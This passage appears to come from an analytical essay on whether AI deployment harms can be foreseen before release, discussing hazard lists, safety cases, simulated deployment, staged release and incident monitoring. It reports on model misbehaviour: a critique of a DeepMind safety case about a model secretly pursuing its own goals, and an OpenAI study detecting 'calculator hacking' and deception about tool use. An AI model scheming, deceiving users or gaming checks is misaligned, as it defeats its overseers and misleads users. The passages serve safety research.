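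Simple programs can also produce surprising results when they interact. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to set the price of a biology textbook. One program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each full round of changes therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million after about 52 rounds. The actual price reached $23.7 million before anyone intervened. Anyone who knew both rules could have calculated this rise beforehand. Agents on Moltbook are harder to predict because they have no such simple rules, and nobody knows in advance which ones will interact.

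*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of the agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. This resembles the process that interests Lane, in which interactions produce new rules for interacting. In the notation for Lane's worlds, the agents may have been adding to M.

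One reason to be cautious about this is that people may have written or directed some of the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the network as having no human users, but *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook a network "any human can control". Wiz found an exposed database containing millions of API keys, which work like passwords for software. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) also warns that the site's novelty and speed make early findings less certain.

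The agents may also have been imitating human forums, which are common in language models' training data. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether their posts are truly social or only an "as-if performance". But according to research that *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) summarizes, upvotes were more concentrated than in human social systems, with the top 10 percent of posts receiving 96.64 percent of them. Agents may treat popularity differently than humans do, or most posts may just have gone unread.

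Researchers could test how predictable the norms on a network like Moltbook are by running many closed copies of it with the same models. If the same norms appeared every time, they would probably be a predictable result of how the models interact, which people could have discovered before Moltbook opened. If each copy developed different norms, the outcome would depend on chance events early in its history. Even then, people might be able to list the norms that could appear.

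A developer releasing a model in 2025 could have foreseen a network of agents and the danger of harmful instructions. The norms that agents would adopt and the companies that would control such networks were still undecided. Meta, for example, bought the agent network Moltbook in March 2026, about six weeks after it opened. Some of these norms may turn out to be ones that nobody could have described in 2025, but the early studies of Moltbook do not identify a clear example.

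## Whether analysis before release can reduce the uncertainty

Since nobody can name every future use of a model, it may seem pointless to study the unnamed ones before release. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Some harms depend on people, products or institutions that do not exist at release.
2. Nobody can yet state propositions about these things.
3. Analysis reduces uncertainty only about propositions that somebody can state.
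4. Therefore, analysis before release cannot reduce the uncertainty about these harms.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find something wrong with at least one of them.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true. The trouble that Protestant smugglers later caused the Church depended on Protestants, who did not exist in 1501. But a harm can involve something new without depending on it. If a thief sells a stolen bicycle through an app written last month, the owner is no worse off than if the thief had sold it at a street market. An analyst who knew about bicycle theft but not about the app missed only a detail of the harm.

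The second premise is too broad. People could name flying machines long before anyone built one, so the premise is true only of things that nobody can describe in enough detail to make the decision.

The third premise overlooks general statements, which can settle cases that nobody has thought of. One that Manuzio could have been sure of concerns a peddler's load:

∀x (x is a peddler → x does not carry a ton of books on his back)

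This covers Protestant peddlers, although he had no word for them. Similarly, engineers who know that a bridge can hold 40 tons also know it can hold a 30-ton vehicle of a type nobody has designed yet.

A defender of the argument could point out that Manuzio had no beliefs about Protestants in 1501, so his own uncertainty about them can't have decreased. But the engineers can decide how strong to make the bridge without having beliefs about the future vehicle.

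The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that analysis before release can't reveal a harm if nobody can describe what the harm depends on precisely enough to inform the release decision, and no general fact about existing things shows whether it will occur. One example may be the standard for replacing GPT-4o, which users worked out only after that model's release.

### Three meanings of "reduce"

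Strictly speaking, reducing uncertainty means knowing more. But people who ask whether analysis can "reduce" an uncertain danger may also want to know whether it can make them less exposed to the danger or limit the harm if it occurs.

*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, by Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, borrows a distinction from disaster planning between the hazard, such as an earthquake, exposure, meaning the people and property it could reach, and vulnerability, meaning how easily it would harm them. Suppose 10,000 people live near a fault, and an earthquake would injure 5 percent of them, or 500. If half of them move away, it would injure 250. If the rest then strengthen their houses so that it would injure only 1 percent of them, the number falls to 50. These changes reduce the number of injuries even though nobody has learned more about when the earthquake will come.

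The irreducibility argument applies only to the first meaning. A developer that gives 1,000 people access to a model instead of 100 million reduces exposure to whatever the model does, whether or not anyone listed it in advance. A hospital that keeps paper copies of its records is less vulnerable to software failures, whatever their cause.

Reducing exposure is easier than estimating it. Zanotti and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems have such open-ended uses that it's hard to say what could go wrong, whom it would affect, or how badly. A developer may therefore know that a precaution helps without knowing how much danger remains.

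### Listing harms instead of uses

Analysts can start from what might happen to people instead of what people might do with a model. There are countless ways to use a model to steal, but the victims all lose money or property. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes Frederik Pohl, who thought a good science fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam." Horse-drawn vehicles were already blocking the streets of Victorian London, so people knew about traffic jams before they had cars.

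Carpenter and colleagues give examples of broad classes of catastrophe, including disrupted transport and power grid failures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) rates the severity of harms, including deaths, economic damage and environmental damage, on a six-level scale. An analyst can place a harm on this scale without knowing which product or group will cause it.

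Knowing the broad class of a harm does little to help estimate its likelihood, which depends on its causes. Broad classes can also be too vague to act on. In 1500 someone could have listed "authors lose income" as a possible harm of printing, but an author reading this would not have known to learn the Tuscan of Petrarch's time. Neither work compares a list of harms made before a release with the harms that followed. Listing a class is also only a first step, as OpenAI's early mention of emotional reliance on GPT-4o showed.

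A hazard list can include a harm but omit the people involved, and a made-up example shows when that matters. A developer is about to release a model that identifies plants and fungi from photographs. Its hazard list includes "a user eats a poisonous mushroom after the model calls it edible." A year later, somebody invents a game that the list doesn't mention, in which players score points for finding edible wild foods, and a large community forms around it.

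The developer could use either of two safeguards. The first is a filter that looks for questions about eating and adds a warning. It catches 95 percent of the dangerous questions that ordinary foragers ask, but only 10 percent of the players' questions, because the players ask how many points a mushroom is worth. The second safeguard stops the model from identifying any wild mushroom. It works 99 percent of the time, whatever the user wants to know.

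| | Ordinary foragers | Players | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions in a month | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Missed by the filter | 50 | 180 | 230 |
| Missed by the ban on identifying mushrooms | 10 | 2 | 12 |

With the filter, the players add 20 percent to the number of dangerous questions but more than quadruple the number that get through. The developer listed the right harm and measured the filter correctly, but only for the users the model had at the time. With the ban, leaving the players out of the analysis hardly matters, though the ban also makes the model less useful to careful foragers.

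The omission could still matter if the game attracted millions of players, because many dangerous questions would then get past the ban. If most players were children, the same mushroom would do more harm, because a dose that makes an adult ill can kill a child. In Zanotti and colleagues' terms, the new community changes both exposure and vulnerability, even though the hazard was listed from the start.

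### Arguing from limits

A developer can also try to show that a system can't do serious harm whoever uses it, without having to list the possible uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used." If this is true, it covers every future community and product.

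Such a claim is difficult to support with a limited number of tests. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests concentrating on the easiest ways to cause harm. For cyberattacks, the developer identifies the least sophisticated skills that could do unacceptable damage and tests whether the model gives them to an attacker. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones, including some that nobody has listed.

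This step assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for a model. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can excel at one task while failing at another that seems simpler. A model could therefore fail the easy tests and still help with an attack that experts consider difficult.

Goemans and colleagues apply their test only to conventional attacks, which experts understand from experience. They accept that it may be impossible to foresee how entirely new kinds of attack would work, and rely on monitoring after release to detect such attacks. Their template covers only cyber risk, so a complete safety case would also need to show that the developer had identified all the other major areas of risk.

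A dispute over a Google DeepMind safety case shows how a claim about limits can depend on a hidden list. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. To do so, it claimed, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans (S) and an adequate understanding of its own situation (A). Tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these. If H stands for severe harm of this kind, the argument is

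H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore, not H

The first line covers every route to severe harm, including those that nobody has thought of, so a single route that doesn't require both abilities would refute it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) looks for such routes in past accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change got past the ordinary checks without any skilled deception.

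CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, and a model that caused such damage on purpose might need some stealth to get its change accepted, but the reviewers give good reason to doubt that it would need as much stealth as the most skilled humans have. They also complain that the safety case doesn't specify whether "the model" includes its scaffold and tools, or which of the company's employees would use it. Without this information, nobody can tell when the claimed limit stops applying.

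Arguing that a model is too limited to be dangerous also becomes harder as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to rely on this argument mainly in early safety cases, because later systems would cross the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Limits on what a system can do may last longer. If an AI agent can spend no more than $100 a day, its purchases can't cost the owner more than $3,000 in 30 days, however capable it is and whatever new shops open. A cap on the value of Knight Capital's orders would have limited its loss even if nobody had foreseen the faulty software. But a spending cap doesn't prevent other harms, such as an insulting email to a customer. It also works only while somebody enforces it, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't enforce a cap on copies that other people run.

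### Generating scenarios systematically

Carpenter and colleagues want to make the list of possible catastrophes longer. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those known only to God. In "dark speculation", one group writes a detailed story about a catastrophe that has never happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost, then the process repeats with a new story. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, estimating their losses from an imaginary attack that the government describes to them.

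The mathematical part of the proposal compares this process with an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically but might think of a given catastrophe anyway. Let λ be how often the catastrophe happens per year, ξ its average cost, and π the chance that the ordinary analyst thinks of it. On average, that analyst underestimates the yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A catastrophe that happens once in 100 years and costs $200 million has an expected loss of $2 million a year. If π is 25 percent, the ordinary analyst misses $1.5 million of that annual loss on average.

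This result follows largely from the assumptions that the speculators record every scenario they imagine, that the underwriters' estimates of each scenario's cost are right on average, and that the ordinary analyst can't do better. Nobody has yet tested the process on AI, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest that trying it is the best way to find out whether it's useful. They also acknowledge that speculators may favor dramatic stories or ones that resemble past events. Separate underwriters should help with exaggerated stories, because the people who estimate a story's probability haven't spent weeks making it vivid.

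In the model, an unimagined catastrophe is already one of the possibilities, and somebody only has to think of it. This fits the rattlesnake in the mailbox, but people telling stories in 1501 would not have come up with the word "Protestant" in its later meaning. The comparison between the two analysts also leaves out whatever remains unimagined, since neither can detect it. Carpenter and colleagues warn that speculation might make people overconfident about what they have still not imagined. They also expect that new categories of risk may appear over time, which is a reason to repeat the exercise after release.

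Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, breaks an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it to AI by having assessors examine a system's features instead of its uses. They consider its capabilities, specialized knowledge, "affordances" (the access and surroundings that let it act), and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each feature in turn at its highest plausible level, with the others held fixed, and ask what new harms become possible.

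In Venice, an assessor who noted that Manuzio's books were easy to hide, and then considered their possible effects on religion, might have warned that people would smuggle banned religious books. That warning doesn't mention Protestant books specifically, but it would have been enough for an official deciding whether to search peddlers.

The assessors then estimate the probability of each scenario. In a simple case,

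P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

If these are 50, 10 and 2 percent, the result is 0.1 percent. The assessors convert the probability and severity into a risk level, and the final report gives the highest level they found:

reported risk = max(r₁, r₂, …, r_n)

Adding a scenario can raise this number but never lower it. If the ratings are correct, the reported risk is therefore a minimum, and a low score may just mean that the assessors overlooked something.

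Wisakanto and colleagues say it is impossible to list every way that AI could cause harm, and that their method can't "completely address unknown unknowns." They also worry that assessors may stick too closely to the categories and examples provided. Experts who reviewed the method liked its structure, but their approval isn't evidence that it finds more of the harms that later occur. The tool is an early spreadsheet version in its first round of user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest testing predictions on past cases where possible. Assessors could, for example, examine a model from 2022 using only documents from that year, though they would find it hard to ignore what they know about later events.

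### Simulating users and markets

OpenAI has tested whether simulating a model's deployment can predict how it will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations from which the company has removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another AI model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving users about tool use. After release, the researchers count the same kinds of misbehavior in real conversations.

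The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the researchers checked whether the simulation had correctly predicted a rise or a fall. Where they could compare it with OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the older test 54 percent.

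The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it was better than this assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed substantially.

GPT-5.1 had developed a form of misbehavior that was missing from the original list, which the researchers call "calculator hacking". They show that the simulation would have revealed it before release, which is good evidence that the method can find unexpected behavior. But the tendency was already present in the model, so the researchers would have learned about something that already existed. The simulation also underestimated how common the behavior would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

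Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users asked. If the simulated software had matched the real software perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that past conversations can be a good guide to the next few months. It is weaker evidence about small new communities, because they barely affect an average. If a new group accounts for 0.1 percent of conversations and the model misbehaves ten times as often with them as with everyone else, the overall rate rises by only 0.9 percent.

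The conversations also came only from people who already used ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from other companies' products, which reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface. For both reasons, the simulation would not include a business started after the release.

Developers could instead use a language model to simulate users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people. Both the simulators and the people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative, rarely showed frustration and tended to provide all their information at once. The customer-service agent succeeded more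 often with them than with real people.

Simulators also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Simulated users also revealed different failures than real users did. A developer that tested the mushroom filter on simulated users could therefore overestimate how well it protects existing communities, even before any new ones form.

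Researchers chose the tasks in both studies, so neither shows whether simulated people would invent a new use. Even if simulated people did invent one, the simulation might not include its consequences. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that tested customer-service agents in simulation before release. The company could run 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught several faults, including failures to call the right tools. But it replaced any tool that could change something in the real world with an imitation, so it didn't test the effects of those changes.

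A simulated market would have to include those effects and the companies that respond to them. If the modeler decides in advance which kinds of company can exist, no new kind will appear. Language models playing entrepreneurs might propose businesses that the modeler had not thought of, and some might be worth adding to a hazard list. To find out how useful the proposals are, researchers would have to record them before release and compare them with the businesses that people later started.

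### Howell's case against risk-based rules

Some critics think governments should rely less on such analysis. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Risk management requires some knowledge of the possible outcomes, but generative AI systems are highly adaptable, and people will use them in complex, changing societies. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while people learn about the technology. She prefers rules for particular uses, compensation for victims, and insurance, partly because she doesn't want regulation to discourage innovation.

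Howell is right that controlling the hazards on a list does not generally control those missing from it. But many harms are knowable in advance, as deepfakes and spam were before people used AI models such as Stable Diffusion and GPT-3 to make them. Suppose 90 out of 100 serious harms are knowable, and a rule prevents a third of those. It prevents 30 harms, even if it does nothing about the other ten. A developer that fails to look for knowable harms can't excuse itself by pointing out that others were unknowable.

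Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that policymakers should address AI's future risks now, even though they are uncertain and hard to quantify. He imagines scientists warning a government agency that a new technology could do enormous harm, though they can't say precisely how likely this is. The example gives a good reason not to wait for exact probabilities, but it is a weaker reply to Howell's point about unknowable harms, because the scientists can already name the danger.

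Howell's alternatives also depend partly on foresight. A rule for a particular use can't protect anyone until regulators know about the use, so the first victims may get only compensation. An insurer can promise to cover losses from any cause up to a fixed amount, but needs some idea of the likely losses to set a price. This is one reason Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to study imaginary catastrophes. Compensation works well enough if an unforeseen use costs someone $500, but it can't undo a death, and a disaster could cost more than any insurer can pay.

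## Acting when the list of hazards stays open

A developer that can't list every hazard before releasing a model can still prepare to notice new ones and to change course easily. Businesses that launch new products are in a similar position, and Lane and Maxfield gave them advice in 1995.

### Advice to firms that can't see far ahead

Lane and Maxfield argued that such a firm should treat strategy as a continuing set of practices. One is to "populate" its world by working out who is in it and what they are doing. The other is to build generative relationships, partnerships between people who differ from one another that can produce value nobody could have foreseen.

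A firm can't work out by itself which actors and artifacts it is dealing with. Lane points out that identities change quickly during innovation and that each actor sees only part of what the others do, so a firm has to keep comparing its view with other people's. Manuzio, for example, might have thought of the printers in Lyon as distant colleagues until they began selling cheap copies of his books.

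Lane and Maxfield give five conditions for judging how productive such a relationship is likely to be. We can illustrate them using Manuzio's partnership with Andrea Torresani, an experienced printer and bookseller, and Pierfrancesco Barberigo, a nobleman who invested in the press.

| Condition | Meaning | Manuzio's press |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned directedness | The partners want to change the same part of the world | All three wanted to build a market for printed Greek texts |
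| Heterogeneity | They differ in skills, position or resources | Manuzio knew Greek, Torresani knew the trade, and Barberigo had money and political connections |
| Mutual directedness | They want to go on working together | Manuzio married Torresani's daughter, and the families shared a home above the shop |
| Appropriate permissions | They are free to raise the subjects that matter | The partners could press Manuzio to change direction when the Greek books sold slowly |
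| Action opportunities | They can act together on what they learn | The press could print something else |

Mutual directedness usually fails when one partner decides that another is simply ignorant. If the partners avoid every disagreement, they lack the permissions they need.

The developer of the mushroom-identifying model in the earlier example could build such a relationship with a poison information center. Both want to prevent poisonings, but the center's staff hear from victims the developer never meets, and they might be the first to hear about the food-finding game. The relationship would achieve little if a contract stopped the staff from discussing cases with the engineers, or if the engineers had no authority to change the warning filter.

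The evidence for the five conditions is thin. Lane illustrates them with a famous success and doesn't compare it with partnerships that met all five and produced nothing. The advice was also meant for firms looking for new sources of value. A productive relationship can create new hazards as well, as when Manuzio and Bembo's collaboration helped create the small books that smugglers later hid in their clothing.

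### Collingridge's dilemma

Noticing a new hazard is useful only if somebody can still do something about it. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that while a technology is new and easy to change, people don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

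A technology becomes difficult to control partly because people adjust their lives and businesses to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. Such a group had formed around GPT-4o within fifteen months of its release.

The dilemma arises whatever the reason for the early ignorance. *Editors' Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016) mentions asbestos and DDT as technologies whose dangers took a long time to appear. Asbestos fibers could already damage lungs before anyone knew it, so earlier research could have revealed the danger. Research can reveal less about effects that depend on what people have yet to do.

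Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". Suppose a hospital can rent an AI system for $120,000 a year and replace it at any time for $10,000. Alternatively, it can redesign its software around a system that costs only $80,000 a year but would take $500,000 to replace. If p is the chance that it will have to replace the system at the end of five years, the expected costs are

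rented system: $600,000 + $10,000p

built-in system: $400,000 + $500,000p

The rented system is cheaper if p, the probability that the hospital changes its mind, is above about 41 percent. The hospital has to estimate p, but it doesn't have to know the reason it would change its mind, which could be a type of fraud that nobody has invented yet.

Flexibility costs money in this example, and Collingridge accepted that it often does, because large, specialized systems can be cheaper to run. He also thought that competition makes correction harder, because rivals may concentrate on improving one version of a technology and stop looking for alternatives. Genus and Stirling criticize him for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology or how to give those people real influence. Both are especially difficult when some of the affected groups have yet to form.

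### Release as a social experiment

Another response to the dilemma is to introduce a technology gradually and learn from what happens. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of using it. He treats introducing such a technology as an experiment on society, even if no one calls it one, and asks what would make the experiment acceptable.

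Van de Poel began with three codes for research on human beings, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted their rules into 16 conditions. Some rules didn't carry over. Medical researchers have to show that the expected benefits justify the risks, but nobody can calculate that when some outcomes are unknown, so he asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. Individual consent doesn't work either, because a technology may affect people whom nobody can identify in advance, and the information they would need may not exist. Instead, he wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment, and the people in it to be informed, to have a say in how it proceeds and to be able to withdraw.

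Several other conditions deal directly with unlisted hazards, and an organizer can meet all of them without naming the harm beforehand. Somebody should monitor the experiment and be able and willing to stop it. Its organizers should expand it deliberately, contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, and avoid making society dependent on the technology. Any harm should be reversible or, failing that, the victims should receive compensation.

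One objection is that nobody is in control of the experiment. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that a laboratory scientist controls an experiment from outside, but a new technology may depend on laws and on the people who operate it, which puts the experimenter inside the system. OpenAI was in this position with GPT-4o, since users were protesting partly against its own decisions about the model.

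The word "experiment" can also be too reassuring. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, says the word suggests that somebody can cancel or adjust the application, or that people can withdraw. This isn't always true. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where employees may have no practical way to withdraw from a system their employer chose.

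### Releasing in stages

The closest AI equivalent to van de Poel's gradual expansion is staged release, in which a developer gives access to a small group before a larger one, or releases weaker versions before stronger ones. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in order of strength, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. After publishing the smaller versions, which it couldn't take back, it could still have withheld the largest.

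Suppose a model harms a fraction q of its users. The chance that at least one case occurs among the first n users is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the model harms one user in 10,000, the results for groups of different sizes are as follows.

| Users | Chance of at least one case | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 10,000 |

A trial with 30,000 users would therefore probably reveal the problem after harming about three people, while an immediate release to all 100 million users could harm 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users would probably miss it. Even if nobody in the smaller trial was harmed, the true rate could easily be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300,000 victims after a full release.

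These calculations assume that somebody recognizes each case and that later users resemble the early ones. The second assumption fails when a new community forms. A thousand volunteers might use the mushroom model for a year without inventing the game, so the trial couldn't measure the danger to its players. Some uses may also need many users before they appear, as a forum or a market does. Staged release is therefore good at finding harms that are rare among existing users, but the developer has to keep looking for new harms after the last stage.

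### Monitoring and incident reports

Ziosi and colleagues divide the information available after a model's release into three kinds: which products and industries have adopted the model, how people use those products, and what harms and wider effects have been recorded. Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published anonymized statistics on use, but disclosure is limited overall.

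A developer that searches its records only for known kinds of misuse will find only those kinds. It could also sort a random sample of conversations by purpose and count the purposes that appear exactly once, as the customs officer did with books. If a sample of 10,000 contained 20 such purposes in January and 60 in June, the estimated chance that the next conversation would have a new purpose would have risen from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. Most of the new purposes would probably be harmless, but reviewers would know which conversations to check for new hazards. This requires a person or another AI model to examine what users wrote, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the privacy questions remain unresolved.

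Incident reports can reveal harms that never appear in a developer's records. If three companies each hear of one poisoning, each may attribute it to bad luck, but someone who saw all three reports might notice that every victim was playing the same game. If the report form lists only familiar harms, people will file a new harm under the closest match, so the form also needs space for them to describe what happened in their own words.

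Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, already gather reports of harm involving AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may favor events that attract publicity over the most likely or most severe ones. The number of entries therefore doesn't measure how often harm occurs. The collections are more useful for discovering that a kind of harm exists.

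### An assumption that reopens the safety case

A developer that receives a warning needs to know which of its earlier conclusions the warning affects. If its safety case states what it assumes about users, reviewers can check those assumptions against what users do.

In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is supposed to last as long as the system does. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They contrast this with aerospace, where confidence in an aircraft rests on careful decisions during development as well as on tests, and engineers keep reviewing a system until it leaves service. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document is merely a rubber stamp for a decision. Their criticism of the focus on deployment applies less to Buhl and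 colleagues, who asked developers to keep their safety cases up to date.

The developer of the mushroom model could write one assumption like this:

| Part of the safety case | Wording |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The filter catches at least 90 percent of dangerous questions about wild mushrooms, whoever asks them. |
| Evidence at release | In tests, it caught 95 percent of the dangerous questions that ordinary foragers asked. |
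| Monthly check | Reviewers read randomly chosen mushroom conversations, including those that the filter let through, until they have found 200 dangerous questions. |
| Trigger for review | The filter caught fewer than 180 of the 200, or a poison center reports a poisoning that involved the model. |
| Action | Within 24 hours, the developer stops the model from identifying wild mushrooms. It lifts the ban only after revising the safety case. |

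Once the players arrived, the filter caught only 970 of the 1,200 dangerous questions in a month, or 81 percent. Reviewers would therefore expect it to have caught about 162 of the 200 in their sample, which would trigger a review. The true rate would fall below 90 percent once players asked roughly 63 dangerous questions a month, although a sample taken then could show a rate above or below 90 percent.

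The review would begin even though nobody had listed the game, because the trigger depends on how well the filter works. A trigger such as "a new community of users forms" would be much less useful, because small communities form all the time and nobody could say exactly when the condition had been met.

This assumption still covers only poisoning. If crowds of players trampled a nature reserve, the filter's success rate wouldn't change and no poison center would call. Ziosi and colleagues point out more generally that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. The developer therefore needs a way to reopen the whole case when a report doesn't fit any of its assumptions.

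### What developers have committed to

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria, taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 10 percent on a single criterion means the framework barely mentions that practice. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Several criteria concern hazards that are missing from the original list or change over time.

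| Practice | Companies scoring 10% or less | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for unknown kinds of risk, for example through open-ended testing | 12 of 12 | 10% |
| Looking for new kinds of risk after release | 9 of 12 | 50% (Meta and Cohere) |
| Adding newly found risks to the company's risk models | 10 of 12 | 75% (Meta) |
| Testing capabilities again at set intervals | 7 of 12 | 100% (Anthropic) |
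| Tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities | 10 of 12 | 50% (Google DeepMind) |

In its framework, Meta allowed for "entirely new risk domains" and promised new tests for them. But Stelling and colleagues note that the framework's process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it could miss harm from a less capable model.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The scores also require judgment, and the scorers' organization, SaferAI, had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its scores may no longer apply. Even so,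 none of the twelve companies clearly committed to searching for kinds of risk it hadn't already identified.

Companies can sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code requires monitoring after release and asks developers to explain in a report why they released a model. It also asks for a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model's capabilities and for people getting around its safeguards. Such a margin protects against some hazards the developer hasn't identified, but only if they are roughly the size the developer allowed for.

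California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Each company writes its own, so a company that promises little about new risks has few commitments it could be fined for breaking.

### Harm that leaves no time to learn

Learning from release works best when harm builds up slowly, becomes visible early and is reversible. If a model's users double every month and its harm takes six months to show, there will be 64 times as many users as at release when the first cases appear. Other harms happen too quickly for anyone to respond, as when Knight Capital's faulty software did its damage in 45 minutes.

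Harm can also be invisible in any single conversation. Ziosi and colleagues discuss a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The teenager's conversations showed that ChatGPT had given harmful advice in many separate chats over several months. A monitor that judged each chat by itself could miss such a growing danger. Following a person over time would make the pattern easier to see but would also mean watching people much more closely.

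A developer that has published a model's weights may be unable to stop a harm even when it sees the harm clearly. It can correct later versions and warn people, but it has to build any precautions into the published copies before release.

One such precaution is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that this can keep a model from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, though filtering is costly and makes mistakes. Even a filter that works may remove less danger than a new model adds. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30 percent on a hacking test, and its new model would score 90 percent without filtering. If removing material about cyberattacks lowers the new model's score to 80 percent, it still scores 50 percentage points higher than the previous model.

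Removing material from the training data has a clear advantage over running a filter on the developer's own computers, because every copy of the model starts without that material. But a user with suitable data could train a copy to restore some of the lost skill. The test also doesn't show how much damage the model will do, because defenders can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses. The developer can measure those skills before publication, but not how groups that don't exist yet will use them.

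### The case for withholding release

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but this option is valuable only if the developer learns something in the meantime. Suppose publication would bring benefits of $200 million a year for the next five years and a 2 percent chance of a disaster costing $30 billion, which is an expected cost of $600 million.

| Choice | Expected result |
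|---|---|
| Publish now | $1,000 million − $600 million = $400 million |
| Wait a year, find out whether the disaster would happen, and publish only if it would not | 98% × $800 million = $784 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and publish anyway | $800 million − $600 million = $200 million |

Publishing now looks worthwhile, but waiting a year is worth almost twice as much if it settles the question. If the developer learns nothing in that time, waiting costs $200 million. Laboratory tests might reveal a flaw in the model, but they can't show what outsiders would do with the weights while no outsider has access to the model. Hosting the model for a growing number of users would teach the developer more and provide some of the benefits sooner, but it wouldn't reveal everything people might do once they could retrain the model themselves.

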